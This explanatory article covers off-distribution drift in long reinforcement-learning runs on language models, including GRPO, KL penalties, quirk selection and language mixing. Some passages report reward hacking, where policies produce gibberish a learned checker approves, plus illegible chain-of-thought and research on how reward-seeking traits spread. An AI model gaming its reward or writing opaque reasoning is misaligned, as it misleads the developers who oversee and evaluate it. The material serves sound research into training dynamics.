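# Off-distribution drift in long reinforcement-learning runs on language models

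## What is off-distribution drift in reinforcement learning?

Off-distribution drift occurs when a language model, during reinforcement learning, comes to write text that it would rarely have written at the start of training. A well-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on problems with checkable answers. Over the run, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the trained model also sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single solution, although it was rewarded only for giving correct answers and following a simple layout.

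Drift matters to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to see how it reached an answer. It also matters to people who search for flaws in a reward function, because a search limited to fluent text may miss the outputs that a long training run eventually produces.

### The training loop

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Generating a response means picking one of these tokens, adding it to the text and repeating. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to give high probability to the actual next token across trillions of tokens of existing text.

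Reinforcement learning starts from such a model and does not need example responses to copy. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes text generation in ordinary reinforcement-learning terms. The state is the question plus everything the policy has written so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the policy emits an end marker or uses up its token budget.

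In each training step, the policy writes several outputs for each question in a batch, and a reward function scores each output. The update then changes the model's weights to make higher-scoring outputs more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The next step samples from the updated policy, so the training text changes as the model changes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question, for a total of about 5.3 million outputs.

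*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) derives pretraining and reinforcement learning from one formula, in which training raises the probability of each token in proportion to a weight. In pretraining, the weight is 1 for every token of the existing text. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the tokens, and the weight depends on the reward and can be negative.

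An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result. A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as matching a known answer or passing unit tests. The usual alternative is a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. R1-Zero's main reward was both verifiable and outcome-based. DeepSeek added a format reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. Neither reward depended directly on the content of the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

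To turn rewards into updates, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each output with the others for the same question. The result is the output's advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 outputs are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one output is correct, its advantage is about +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all the outputs score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, therefore discards such groups.

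With an outcome reward, every token in an output gets the same advantage. For example, a Chinese word in the middle of a correct English solution gets the same advantage as the step that solved the problem.

### Log-probability, perplexity, entropy and KL divergence

A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives it, measured in nats. It is 0 for a token with a probability of 100%, −0.69 at 50%, and −4.6 at 1%. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

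Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A text whose tokens have an average log-probability of −0.69 has a perplexity of about 2, so predicting each token is about as hard, on average, as guessing a coin toss. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. After drift, the same response can have low perplexity under the policy and high perplexity under the reference model, the fixed copy (usually from the start of the run) that developers use to measure change.

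Entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are. It equals −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens share it equally. A policy can produce gibberish with near certainty, so low entropy does not imply ordinary text.

KL divergence compares two distributions. At each position both models receive the same preceding text, and the divergence is

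KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ p_policy × log(p_policy / p_reference)

again summed over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two agree. Adding it up along the policy's own responses gives the divergence per response, and small numbers grow quickly. At 0.02 nats per token, the policy gives its own tokens a probability that is typically about 2% higher than the reference model does, which looks like almost nothing. Over a response of 10,000 tokens it comes to 200 nats. A typical response is then e²⁰⁰ times, or roughly 10⁸⁷ times, more probable under the policy than under the reference model.

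That sum doesn't show where in the response the change occurs. If a tenth of the tokens accounted for all 200 nats, they would average 0.2 each, and the other 9,000 positions could match the reference model exactly. Trained models do show this kind of concentration. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the divergence between trained models and their bases is largest at the start of a response and then drops sharply. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL, to measure the change in two trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. Over 98% of token positions had barely changed in the version trained under tighter constraints, and over 83% had barely changed even in the version trained with no KL penalty.

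KL divergence also measures any change in probability, whether or not the change is desirable. A divergence of 200 nats could come from better choices at a few decision points in an argument, or from a habit of switching to another language.

### The KL penalty and what happens without it

The standard GRPO objective uses KL divergence as a brake. Leaving out the averaging over questions, outputs and tokens, training maximizes

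min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here ρ is the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The clip keeps any single update small. With ε at 0.2, a common default, the objective stops rewarding an increase once a well-scored token has become 20% more probable. But the clip only compares the current policy with the recent one that sampled the token, so many small updates can add up to a large change. Only the last term compares the policy with the starting model, and the coefficient β sets its strength. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence from the sampled tokens as x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's.

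In practice, the KL penalty is often weak. *DeepSeekMath* sets its coefficient β to 0.04, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* sets it to 0.001 and replaces the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. With these replacements, the penalty slows change within each 400-step stretch but does not limit the total change over 10,400 steps.

Some developers drop the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *DAPO* considers it unnecessary because a model learning long chains of thought will move far from its starting point anyway. Liu and colleagues give a more careful reason. A learned reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was built from, and the penalty keeps the policy producing such text. A rule that checks answers doesn't have this limitation, so it doesn't need the penalty. This argument is sound for the correctness of answers, but it does not cover the wording of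 the reasoning, which the rule never checks. Removing the penalty also saves the memory that the reference model takes up.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when β is zero, the objective does not depend on the starting model, and infinitely many policies tie for the best score under a pass/fail reward. Dymetman's toy example has five possible outputs, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are correct. Without a penalty, a policy that always produces the first output scores the same as one that varies among all three, even if that first output is a garbled solution ending in the right number. As β shrinks toward zero without reaching it, the ideal policy approaches probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 on the correct outputs, which match their relative proportions in the starting model.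 So in theory, even a tiny penalty breaks the tie in favour of text the starting model was likely to produce. Dymetman also argues that real networks cannot represent this ideal policy exactly, and that lowering β tends to concentrate them on a few outputs instead.

The experiments suggest that removing the KL penalty lets a model drift in different directions rather than pushing it in one. In *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), a study of machine translation, responses trained without the penalty first got shorter and then trended longer, and large quality gains came before the growth. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), GRPO produced shorter answers as the penalty's coefficient, β, got smaller, and some answers contained no reasoning. *APO* (2025) trained a model that handles images as well as text. The version trained without the penalty did better at most steps,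 but its reasoning later declined while the penalized version kept improving, and it did worse on general benchmarks. The paper attributes the decline to forgetting.

### What counts as drift

Off-distribution drift is movement of the policy toward text whose individual tokens have low probability under the reference model, or text that the reference model would rarely produce as a whole. The second condition covers cases like repetition. Once a sentence has appeared five times, a language model usually assigns high probability to a sixth copy, so each token looks ordinary even though the reference model would seldom have entered the loop.

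Drift has five visible forms:

- Language mixing: the output switches language partway, as R1-Zero did between English and Chinese.
- Repetition: words or passages recur without adding anything, which *DAPO* reports in excessively long samples.
- Extreme length: responses grow far beyond what the task seems to need; DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens during the run.
- Odd formatting: symbols, code blocks or layout turn up where they serve no reader, and DeepSeek filtered code blocks and long paragraphs out of the chains of thought that it reused as training data.
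- Illegible reasoning: the chain of thought stops making sense to people, as in a GPT-5 trace full of stray quotation marks and fragments such as "Ear illusions".

That last trace comes from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces it.

Identifying a striking habit in a trained model as drift requires a comparison with the starting model. Liu and colleagues put 500 mathematics questions to R1-Zero's base model and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait". Many readers had attributed R1-Zero's "aha moments", where it stops and reconsiders, to reinforcement learning. Training raised the probability of such self-reflection, so it appeared more often, but it was hardly a new kind of text.

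Whether a behavior counts as drift also depends on what it is compared with. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as divergence from human language, not from the starting model, so they doubt that language mixing qualifies, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence. It does qualify when compared with a reference model that seldom switches. Their definition is closer to what a human reader cares about, but nobody can compute the distribution of all human language, whereas a saved copy of the starting model gives exact probabilities.

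### Reward exploitation and collapse

People often mention drift together with two other problems of long runs, reward exploits and collapse. A reward exploit is an output that scores high on the reward function without doing what the designers wanted. Collapse means that the model gets worse at the task. Drift concerns only how the model's text compares with the reference model's, so it can occur without either. For example, R1-Zero mixed languages in its solutions while its answers became more often correct.

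An exploit can look like ordinary text. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, bare answers earned reward without the reasoning the designers wanted, and short answers are normal for a language model. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed runs, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Such a gap between reward and accuracy suggests an exploit even if the text reads normally.

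Researchers speak of "entropy collapse" when the policy's next-token choices become nearly fixed. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), entropy under GRPO starts near 0.25 nats, drops sharply within 50 steps and approaches zero. Entropy collapse is different from a collapse in performance, because the policy may still answer correctly, but the two can happen together. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) followed a model that had gone through 5.8 passes of supervised training before reinforcement learning. As its entropy dropped further between steps 50 and 200, its pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct) fell from 0.527 to 0.176. By step 400 it had recovered only to 0.331.

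Drift, an exploit and collapse all occurred in one run described in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a two-part checker. A rule-based matcher checked each answer first, and a small fine-tuned language model rechecked the answers it rejected. To test whether the reward was accurate, they had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. At around iteration 450, the training reward rose sharply above GPT-4o's grades because the policy was producing answers such as a lone "{" or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the small model approved. GPT-4o's grades then fell steeply, and so did accuracy on the test problems. The gibberish was drift, its approval by the small model was an exploit, and the fall in accuracy was collapse. When the researchers used the rule-based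 matcher alone, or paired it with the same small model before fine-tuning, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades.

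## Why does training change wording that the reward does not score?

In the run Huang and colleagues described, gibberish spread because a checker rewarded it. But much drift, such as R1-Zero's language mixing, has no such direct cause.

Wording that the reward does not score can change in three ways. The new wording may help the model reach correct answers, in which case training favours it indirectly. It may do nothing useful but tend to occur in successful outputs, so training reinforces it too. Or the wording may drift randomly because nothing constrains it. These changes can look the same in a finished model, so telling them apart usually takes an experiment.

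### Wording that helps

A model uses its chain of thought as input when it writes the answer, so the wording of a step can affect whether the answer is right. If a phrasing makes the right answer more likely, outputs that contain it succeed more often, and training makes it more common, whether or not people can understand it.

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) suggests that drift in wording could begin with ordinary words used in slightly unusual senses. One example is "watchers", which OpenAI's model o3 used for people who might be reading its reasoning. With more training, such senses could move further from normal use. Meaningless filler might also help the model by pushing an unproductive line of reasoning further back in the context, which would make the model less likely to continue it.

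Before reasoning models existed, researchers saw rewards change language in agents that learned to communicate. Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) started with small networks that knew no language and gave them a set of abstract symbols. As Sullivan and Koller recount, a reward for reaching goals was enough for these agents to invent codes that combined symbols in a language-like way. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) started with language models and trained them on referential games, in which one agent describes an item and another picks it out. The agents' language drifted, and some words changed meaning.

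So a reward for successful communication can create a new code or change an existing language. In those communication games, however, the reward depended on whether another agent understood the message, so a word could change its meaning without lowering the reward only if speaker and listener changed together. In a reasoning model, the same network writes and reads the text, so every update changes both writer and reader, and no outside listener keeps the old meaning in use. That should make private meanings easier to acquire, but researchers still disagree about whether the strange words in current models contribute to the models' reasoning.

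### Useless wording that accompanies success

Suppose a model happens to repeat a word just after a good piece of reasoning, and its answer is correct. Training reinforces both the reasoning and the repetition, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the word after similar reasoning. 1a3orn calls such wording a spandrel, a term from evolutionary biology for a by-product with no function of its own.

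For example, the policy might write eight outputs for one question, four of them correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct output has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. A useless phrase such as "indeed indeed" appears in three of the correct outputs and one of the wrong ones.

| Number of outputs | Correct? | Quirk? | Advantage of each | Total push on the quirk |
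|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | +1 | +3 |
| 1 | yes | no | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | no | yes | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | no | no | −1 | 0 |

The net push is +2, or 0.25 per output, although the quirk contributed nothing. That average is also the covariance between the quirk and the advantage. Let s be 1 for an output with the quirk and 0 for one without it. Then

Cov(s, A) = mean(s × A) − mean(s) × mean(A)

Advantages within a group average zero, so the last term disappears and leaves 2/8 = 0.25.

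Suppose the eight outputs are everything the policy can write, and each is equally likely. If an update multiplies the probability of each correct output by 1.1 and of each wrong one by 0.9, the quirk's share rises from 50% to (3 × 1.1 + 0.9)/8, or 52.5%. The gain of 2.5 percentage points equals the size of the update, 0.1, times the covariance. If such updates continued until the policy never answered wrongly, the share would reach 75%, the quirk's share among correct outputs. It would then stop changing, because every advantage would be zero.

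Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general version of this result. Let ω be an output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The new average of s is the old policy's average of ω × s, and ω itself averages 1. Subtracting the old average of s therefore gives

change in the average of s = Cov(ω, s)

This holds exactly for any fixed property of the text. It is a case of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency under natural selection. The paper compares the effect to Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes. Starting in 1959, Belyaev bred them only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

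For a quirk that an output either has or lacks, the covariance with advantage equals

p × (1 − p) × (average advantage with the quirk − average advantage without it)

where p is the share of outputs with the quirk. Researchers can check the sign for a real habit by comparing the average advantage of, for example, mixed-language outputs with that of the others. The factor p × (1 − p) also means that a rare quirk spreads slowly at first. For the same gap in advantage, the push at a share of 1% is about 25 times smaller than at 50%. If every step raised a quirk's odds by 1%, the quirk would need about 70 steps to go from 1% of outputs to 2%, and about 460 to reach half of them, a small part of R1-Zero's 10,400.

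A quirk of wording grows in this way only if it stays associated with success. GRPO compares each output only with other outputs for the same question, so a quirk gains nothing from being more common on easy questions. But a quirk could plausibly be associated with success among answers to the same question. For instance, an output that uses up its token budget before giving an answer earns no reward, so any habitual closing phrase will tend to accompany success.

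### One score for thousands of tokens

The quirk becomes more common in this example because every token in an output gets the same advantage, whether or not it led to the answer. The algorithm can separate useful words from useless ones only statistically, from many outputs where one appears without the other. If a repetition nearly always follows a good step, there are few such outputs.

Training changes unscored wording more when outputs are long, even if the loss has no length bias. A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information, whether the output has 100 tokens or 10,000. But a longer output has room for more quirks, and by chance some will appear mostly in successful outputs. Suppose four of eight outputs pass, and a quirk unrelated to success appears in four of the eight. If each passing output with the quirk adds 1 to its push and each failing one subtracts 1, then 17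 of the 70 equally likely arrangements give a net push of +2 or more. Among 1,000 such quirks, about 240 would get a push that large from a single group.

A model uses the same parameters to compute the probability of every sentence, so an update that makes a repetition more likely after one algebra step can also make it more likely after similar steps in other text. The repetition then appears in more training outputs, which gives training more chances to reinforce it.

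Soubki and colleagues observed a habit carrying over to new questions. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on four-option arithmetic problems whose prompts included an answer suggested by someone else. Only correct answers earned reward. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half of the time followed almost every wrong suggestion on a separate set of 512 questions. Models whose suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time did not. A random guess is right 25% of the time, so following the better suggestions was a useful shortcut during training rather than an accidental quirk.

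A simulation in the same paper isolates the accidental kind. The policy was a table of probabilities for 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward. The researchers also gave some answers a trait that correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no answer had the trait, it could not spread. The table shared nothing between prompts, so selection alone can produce the effect without a neural network.

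But the association can fade quickly. Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model over 20 training steps on school mathematics problems. Features that initially correlated positively with reward generally grew stronger and negatively correlated ones grew weaker, but both levelled off after three to five steps, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. A steady gain of 1% per step over thousands of steps is therefore doubtful for most quirks.

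Their covariance estimates closely tracked the measured changes, with a correlation of 0.98 for the internal features. Because the equation is an identity, this agreement mainly shows that they took enough samples. The equation doesn't explain why a trait accompanies success, and it can't forecast a run because calculating ω requires the model after the update. Soubki and colleagues describe it only as a way of accounting for changes.

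Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It is meant to test arguments about how misaligned traits spread, which have so far been mostly verbal. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reasoning about what will earn reward.

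*Physics of RL* reaches a similar prediction with a toy model in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at the start. Plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, the variety needed is nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. The argument extends to wording. Training reinforces a habit in every kind of task where it accompanies success, so varied training should favour general writing habits over specialised ones.

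A quirk that starts out useless may also become useful later. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, the researcher Jozdien argues that strange tokens can end up helping slightly even if they play no direct part in the reasoning, because the model has learned to reason with them present and removing them puts it in a somewhat unfamiliar situation. A drop in accuracy when an experimenter deletes a quirk therefore does not prove that the quirk spread because it helped.

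### Undirected change

A quirk unrelated to success gets no push on average, but individual groups can still move it. When such a quirk appears in four of eight outputs, the net push is zero in 36 of the 70 possible arrangements, positive in 17 and negative in 17. These pushes add up to a random walk. After 100 groups the total is typically within about 15 of zero, whereas a quirk pushed by +2 in every group would reach 200. Noise therefore moves any one quirk much less than selection would, but it affects every feature of the text at once.

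On hard questions the noise is skewed. Suppose that only one of 16 outputs is correct and that a quirk appears in one output at random. The quirk has a 15 in 16 chance of appearing in a wrong output, where it gets an advantage of −0.26, and a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in the correct one, where it gets +3.87. The average is still zero, but a single chance appearance in the correct output strongly reinforces the quirk.

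Something similar may have happened with CWM, Meta's open-weight code model. According to a passage from Meta's report, quoted by another commenter on 1a3orn's post, gibberish usually lowers reward and becomes rarer early in training. But it "can increase later when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced", especially on agentic software engineering tasks. The passage fits either a few lucky successes or a lasting association between gibberish and success.

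Without a KL penalty, random changes can accumulate, and training can end at any of the infinitely many policies that tie for the best score in Dymetman's analysis. Sullivan and Koller prove that an outcome reward sets no limit on this drift. Expected reward depends on the total probability of the correct answer across all possible chains of thought, so the chains can change without lowering it. For any amount of drift, there is a sequence of checkpoints that ends with more drift and whose expected reward never falls. Supervised fine-tuning sets a finite limit because the model must match a fixed distribution of example texts, including their reasoning.

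The proof shows only what training permits, so it does not predict what an actual run will do. Sullivan and Koller cite Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who argue that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. They propose that large drift occurs mainly on tasks that are new to the model, where it cannot succeed just by using its existing behavior more often.

To test this, they trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with five runs of reinforcement learning and five of supervised fine-tuning per model. Qwen2.5-1.5B could already solve many of the problems, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from about 61% to 79%. The 61% includes correct answers after which the model ran on into new questions. The other two models had more to learn. Llama-3.2-1B went from 8% to 23% and Gemma-3-1B from 3% to 12%.

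Three other models then read growing portions of each solution, without the question, and tried to guess its final answer. For Llama and Gemma, the answer was harder to guess from reasoning produced after reinforcement learning than from reasoning produced after fine-tuning, but this was not the case for Qwen. The area between the two curves was −0.24 for Llama, −0.17 for Gemma and +0.02 for Qwen, and the pattern held when checkpoints of similar accuracy were compared. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma drifted less than Llama because it succeeded too rarely to get many updates.

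This is weak evidence for the link with new tasks. Qwen was the only model that already knew much of the task, and it also differs from the others in other ways. The fine-tuned models had learned from written solutions, which may have made their text clearer and caused part of the gap.

In another test, models from different runs read each other's reasoning. Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning did worse at this than their fine-tuned counterparts, while Qwen models trained with it did better. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each drifting run develops its own way of writing, as one would expect if chance determines which quirks become common. But the outside readers also struggled with the Llama and Gemma text, so it may be hard for anyone to follow. A better test would compare how well each model follows its own reasoning with how well it follows reasoning from the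 other runs.

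## Why do models begin to mix languages?

Language mixing is the easiest form of drift to measure, because a program can count the words in each language. This makes it useful for testing whether new wording spreads because it helps, because it appears in outputs that succeed for other reasons, or by chance.

R1-Zero drew attention to language mixing in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The company suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit the model, so its prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer but didn't specify what the reasoning should contain. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's output was hard to read and mixed languages, and attributes the mixing to the base model's pretraining on several languages, especially English and Chinese. While training R1-Zero's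 successor, R1, DeepSeek saw mixing particularly when the training questions were in several languages, and it added a reward for staying in one language.

R1-Zero learned to write both languages in pretraining. But DeepSeek-V3, a chat model trained from the same base, seldom mixes them, so the later training must matter too.

### The stage at which mixing appears

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families at successive stages of training. Each model solved MATH500, a set of 500 school and early undergraduate problems, in both English and Chinese. A program removed the formulas, which look the same in either language, and recorded each switch between languages in the remaining text.

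On the Chinese questions, Qwen2.5-32B switched languages at least once in 14.8% of its solutions after pretraining alone. After supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, the rate was 8.8%, probably because people write and prefer answers in a single language. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family trained with verifiable rewards, switched in 77.4% of its solutions, with an average of 7.2 switches per problem. It switched in only 0.6% of its solutions to the English questions, so nearly all of its mixing was English appearing in Chinese text.

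Li and colleagues conclude that training with verifiable rewards triggers language mixing. Their results for other models make this less clear. QwQ-32B switched languages in 29.2% of its Chinese solutions, but those solutions were also much longer. It switched about once every 590 tokens, close to the pretrained model's rate of about once every 670. For that model, reinforcement learning may only have undone the effect of the supervised stage. Li and colleagues call their claim preliminary because the models differ in more than one stage of training.

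Oddly, Li and colleagues found that R1-Zero switched languages in 10.9% of its Chinese solutions and none of its English ones, while R1, which DeepSeek had rewarded for not mixing, switched in 27.1% of its Chinese ones. They suspect this is because their decoding method always took the most probable next token, whereas DeepSeek sampled at random during training. Their method would never produce a switch that had a 5% chance at some point in a solution, but random sampling sometimes would. Rates of mixing are therefore hard to compare between studies that decode differently.

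Following one model through a single run avoids some of these problems. Li and colleagues took checkpoints from Tina-Open-RS1, a GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been trained to imitate R1. They had each checkpoint answer English MATH500 problems and compared the scores of mixed-language and single-language responses.

| Training step | Share of responses that mix | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
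|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none |

Selection seems to explain the mixing up to step 800, since mixed responses scored higher. At step 1,200 single-language responses scored higher, but mixing still went on to reach 100%.

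That reversal may be noise. Every share in the table is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that each checkpoint had only 64 responses. If so, the single-language score at step 1,200 comes from nine responses. Such a small sample would also make the gaps at the earlier steps less reliable than they look. Li and colleagues also measured the gaps against the average of all responses at a checkpoint, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same question, so some of the gap could reflect which questions tend to produce mixed-language responses. Even a reliable gap would show only a correlation between mixing and success.

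### From mixing to a complete switch

Sometimes a model switches almost entirely to the second language. In *Cross-lingual Collapse*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) translated the GSM8K problems into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian and trained small models on them with GRPO. In the most extreme run, the share of Ukrainian words in Llama-3.2-3B's test solutions fell from 98% to 0.3%, and nearly all the rest were English. Its accuracy on the Ukrainian questions rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. Most of the language change happened between steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also climbed steeply.

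Selection by the reward explains both why the model shifts toward English and when it does. Before training, the model solved 80% of the English test questions but only 54% of the Ukrainian ones, so a solution that happened to be in English probably had a better chance of earning the reward. Like any rare quirk, English would spread slowly at first and faster as it became common, so a long quiet period would come before a sudden change.

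But a gap in accuracy between the two languages is not enough to cause a switch. The same Llama model was even weaker in Korean, solving 47% of the questions before training, yet training on Korean questions lowered its share of Korean words only from 90.5% to 82.4%. The share of Chinese words barely changed in the Chinese run. Park and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to how much text in each language the models saw in pretraining. That doesn't fit Qwen2.5-1.5B, which kept 99.3% Ukrainian words after training on Ukrainian questions, even though it solved 74% of the English questions and 35% of the Ukrainian ones before training. GRPO can reinforce an English solution only after the model has written one. Whether a switch starts may therefore depend on a few early successes, and so partly on luck.

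Training on harder problems made Qwen2.5-1.5B more likely to switch out of Korean. After 1,000 steps on Korean GSM8K questions, it still wrote 94.3% Korean words on the GSM8K test and 88.0% on a Korean MATH500. Park and colleagues then trained it on a mixture that included harder problems. After 2,000 steps, the shares were 14.5% and 2.1%, and accuracy on the Korean MATH500 had risen from 25.7% to 46.7%. The second run was twice as long, but length alone doesn't explain the difference, because the share of Korean words on MATH500 was already down to 69% after 1,000 steps.

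Across models and input languages, finished models also divide their reasoning more evenly among languages on harder tasks, and more evenly in science and mathematics than in other subjects. Mixing is most common when the question is in neither English nor Chinese, which suggests that models fall back on these two. Part of the effect of difficulty comes from length. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote longer solutions to harder problems, and a longer solution has more places to switch. But Li and colleagues found that its switches per token also rose slightly as solutions got longer.

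Park and colleagues describe the collapse as largely irreversible. They took a Qwen model that had learned from R1's outputs and trained it with another round of GRPO on Korean questions, and the share of Korean words in its output fell steeply. This result only weakly supports their claim, because they tried to reverse the collapse with the same kind of training that causes it.

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) saw a complete switch in two more languages in *Beyond English-Centric Training*. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who studied answer checkers.) They trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on mathematics questions translated into Chinese or German, then tested it on a six-language version of MATH500. They also tried to keep the reasoning in the question's language, either with an instruction alone or with an instruction and a reward for consistency.

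| Training questions | Chinese questions answered in Chinese | German questions answered in German | Average accuracy, six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (pretrained model) | 91.4% | 94.5% | 30.9% |
| English | 89.0% | 96.2% | 55.7% |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| Chinese, with instruction | 99.6% | 97.3% | 53.7% |
| German | 4.8% | 0.0% | 61.4% |
| German, with instruction | 52.4% | 0.0% | 60.5% |
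| German, with instruction and reward | 99.8% | 99.9% | 52.0% |

Training on Chinese questions produced a model that never kept to Chinese, while training on English questions barely changed how often the model kept to Chinese or German. A reward for switching into English would explain this difference. A model trained only on English questions already reasons in English, so switching earns no extra reward and the model never learns to do it. Supervised fine-tuning on German solutions instead produced a model that answered 99.1% of German questions in German.

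Traces of the original language can remain even when the score is 0%. In a sample solution to a German question about a bake sale, the model reasons in English but still calls the biscuits "Kekse".

Accuracy fell much more when the model actually stayed in the requested language. The instruction to stay in German left German consistency at 0.0%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Once the reward had raised consistency to 99.9%, accuracy was 9.4 points lower than in the unrestricted run. In the Chinese run, the instruction worked by itself, and accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

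Most of the lasting loss in accuracy probably comes from having to reason in German, not from competition between the consistency and accuracy rewards, which each made up half of the total. When every output in a group is in the right language, they all receive the same consistency score, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Dividing by the standard deviation then restores the accuracy reward to its full weight. The two rewards could still have conflicted early in the run.

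### A stronger language or the switching itself?

Mixing languages might help in two ways. The model may be better at mathematics in English, so any shift toward English helps. Or combining languages may itself be useful, for example by letting the model pick the more exact word from either. If so, mixed reasoning should beat reasoning in either language alone.

Li and colleagues argue for a combination of causes. In QwQ-32B-Preview's solutions, they found English terms that are shorter or more exact than their Chinese equivalents. For instance, "undefined" takes one token, while each of its two Chinese equivalents takes two. Other switches look like habit, as when "wait" or "Final Answer" appears in English in a Chinese solution. The model also sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck, but it often still failed.

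To test how language mixing affects accuracy, researchers prevented a model from choosing English words when it answered Chinese questions. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 90.6% to 85.0%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). But its accuracy improved on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance examination.

Both results make sense if the model does better in English on MATH500 and in Chinese on Gaokao Cloze. When the MATH500 questions were in English, the model scored 92.6% with almost no mixing, so mixed reasoning did better than Chinese alone but no better than English. On Gaokao Cloze, it scored 84.3% on the English versions, 87.7% on the Chinese ones with mixing allowed, and higher still in Chinese alone. The comparison is imperfect because translation can make a question harder or easier, but it gives no sign of a benefit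 from combining languages. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may itself do some damage by removing phrases the model habitually uses.

They then blocked or forced a language switch at a single position and let the model finish the solution. They tested 2,670 positions in solutions to Gaokao Cloze problems. Switching made no difference to whether the answer was correct at about 76% of positions, turned a wrong answer into a right one at 14%, and did the reverse at 10%. Many of these changes may be accidental, since switches hurt nearly as often as they helped, and altering any word can change the rest of a long solution. Replacing words with synonyms in the same language would show how often that happens.

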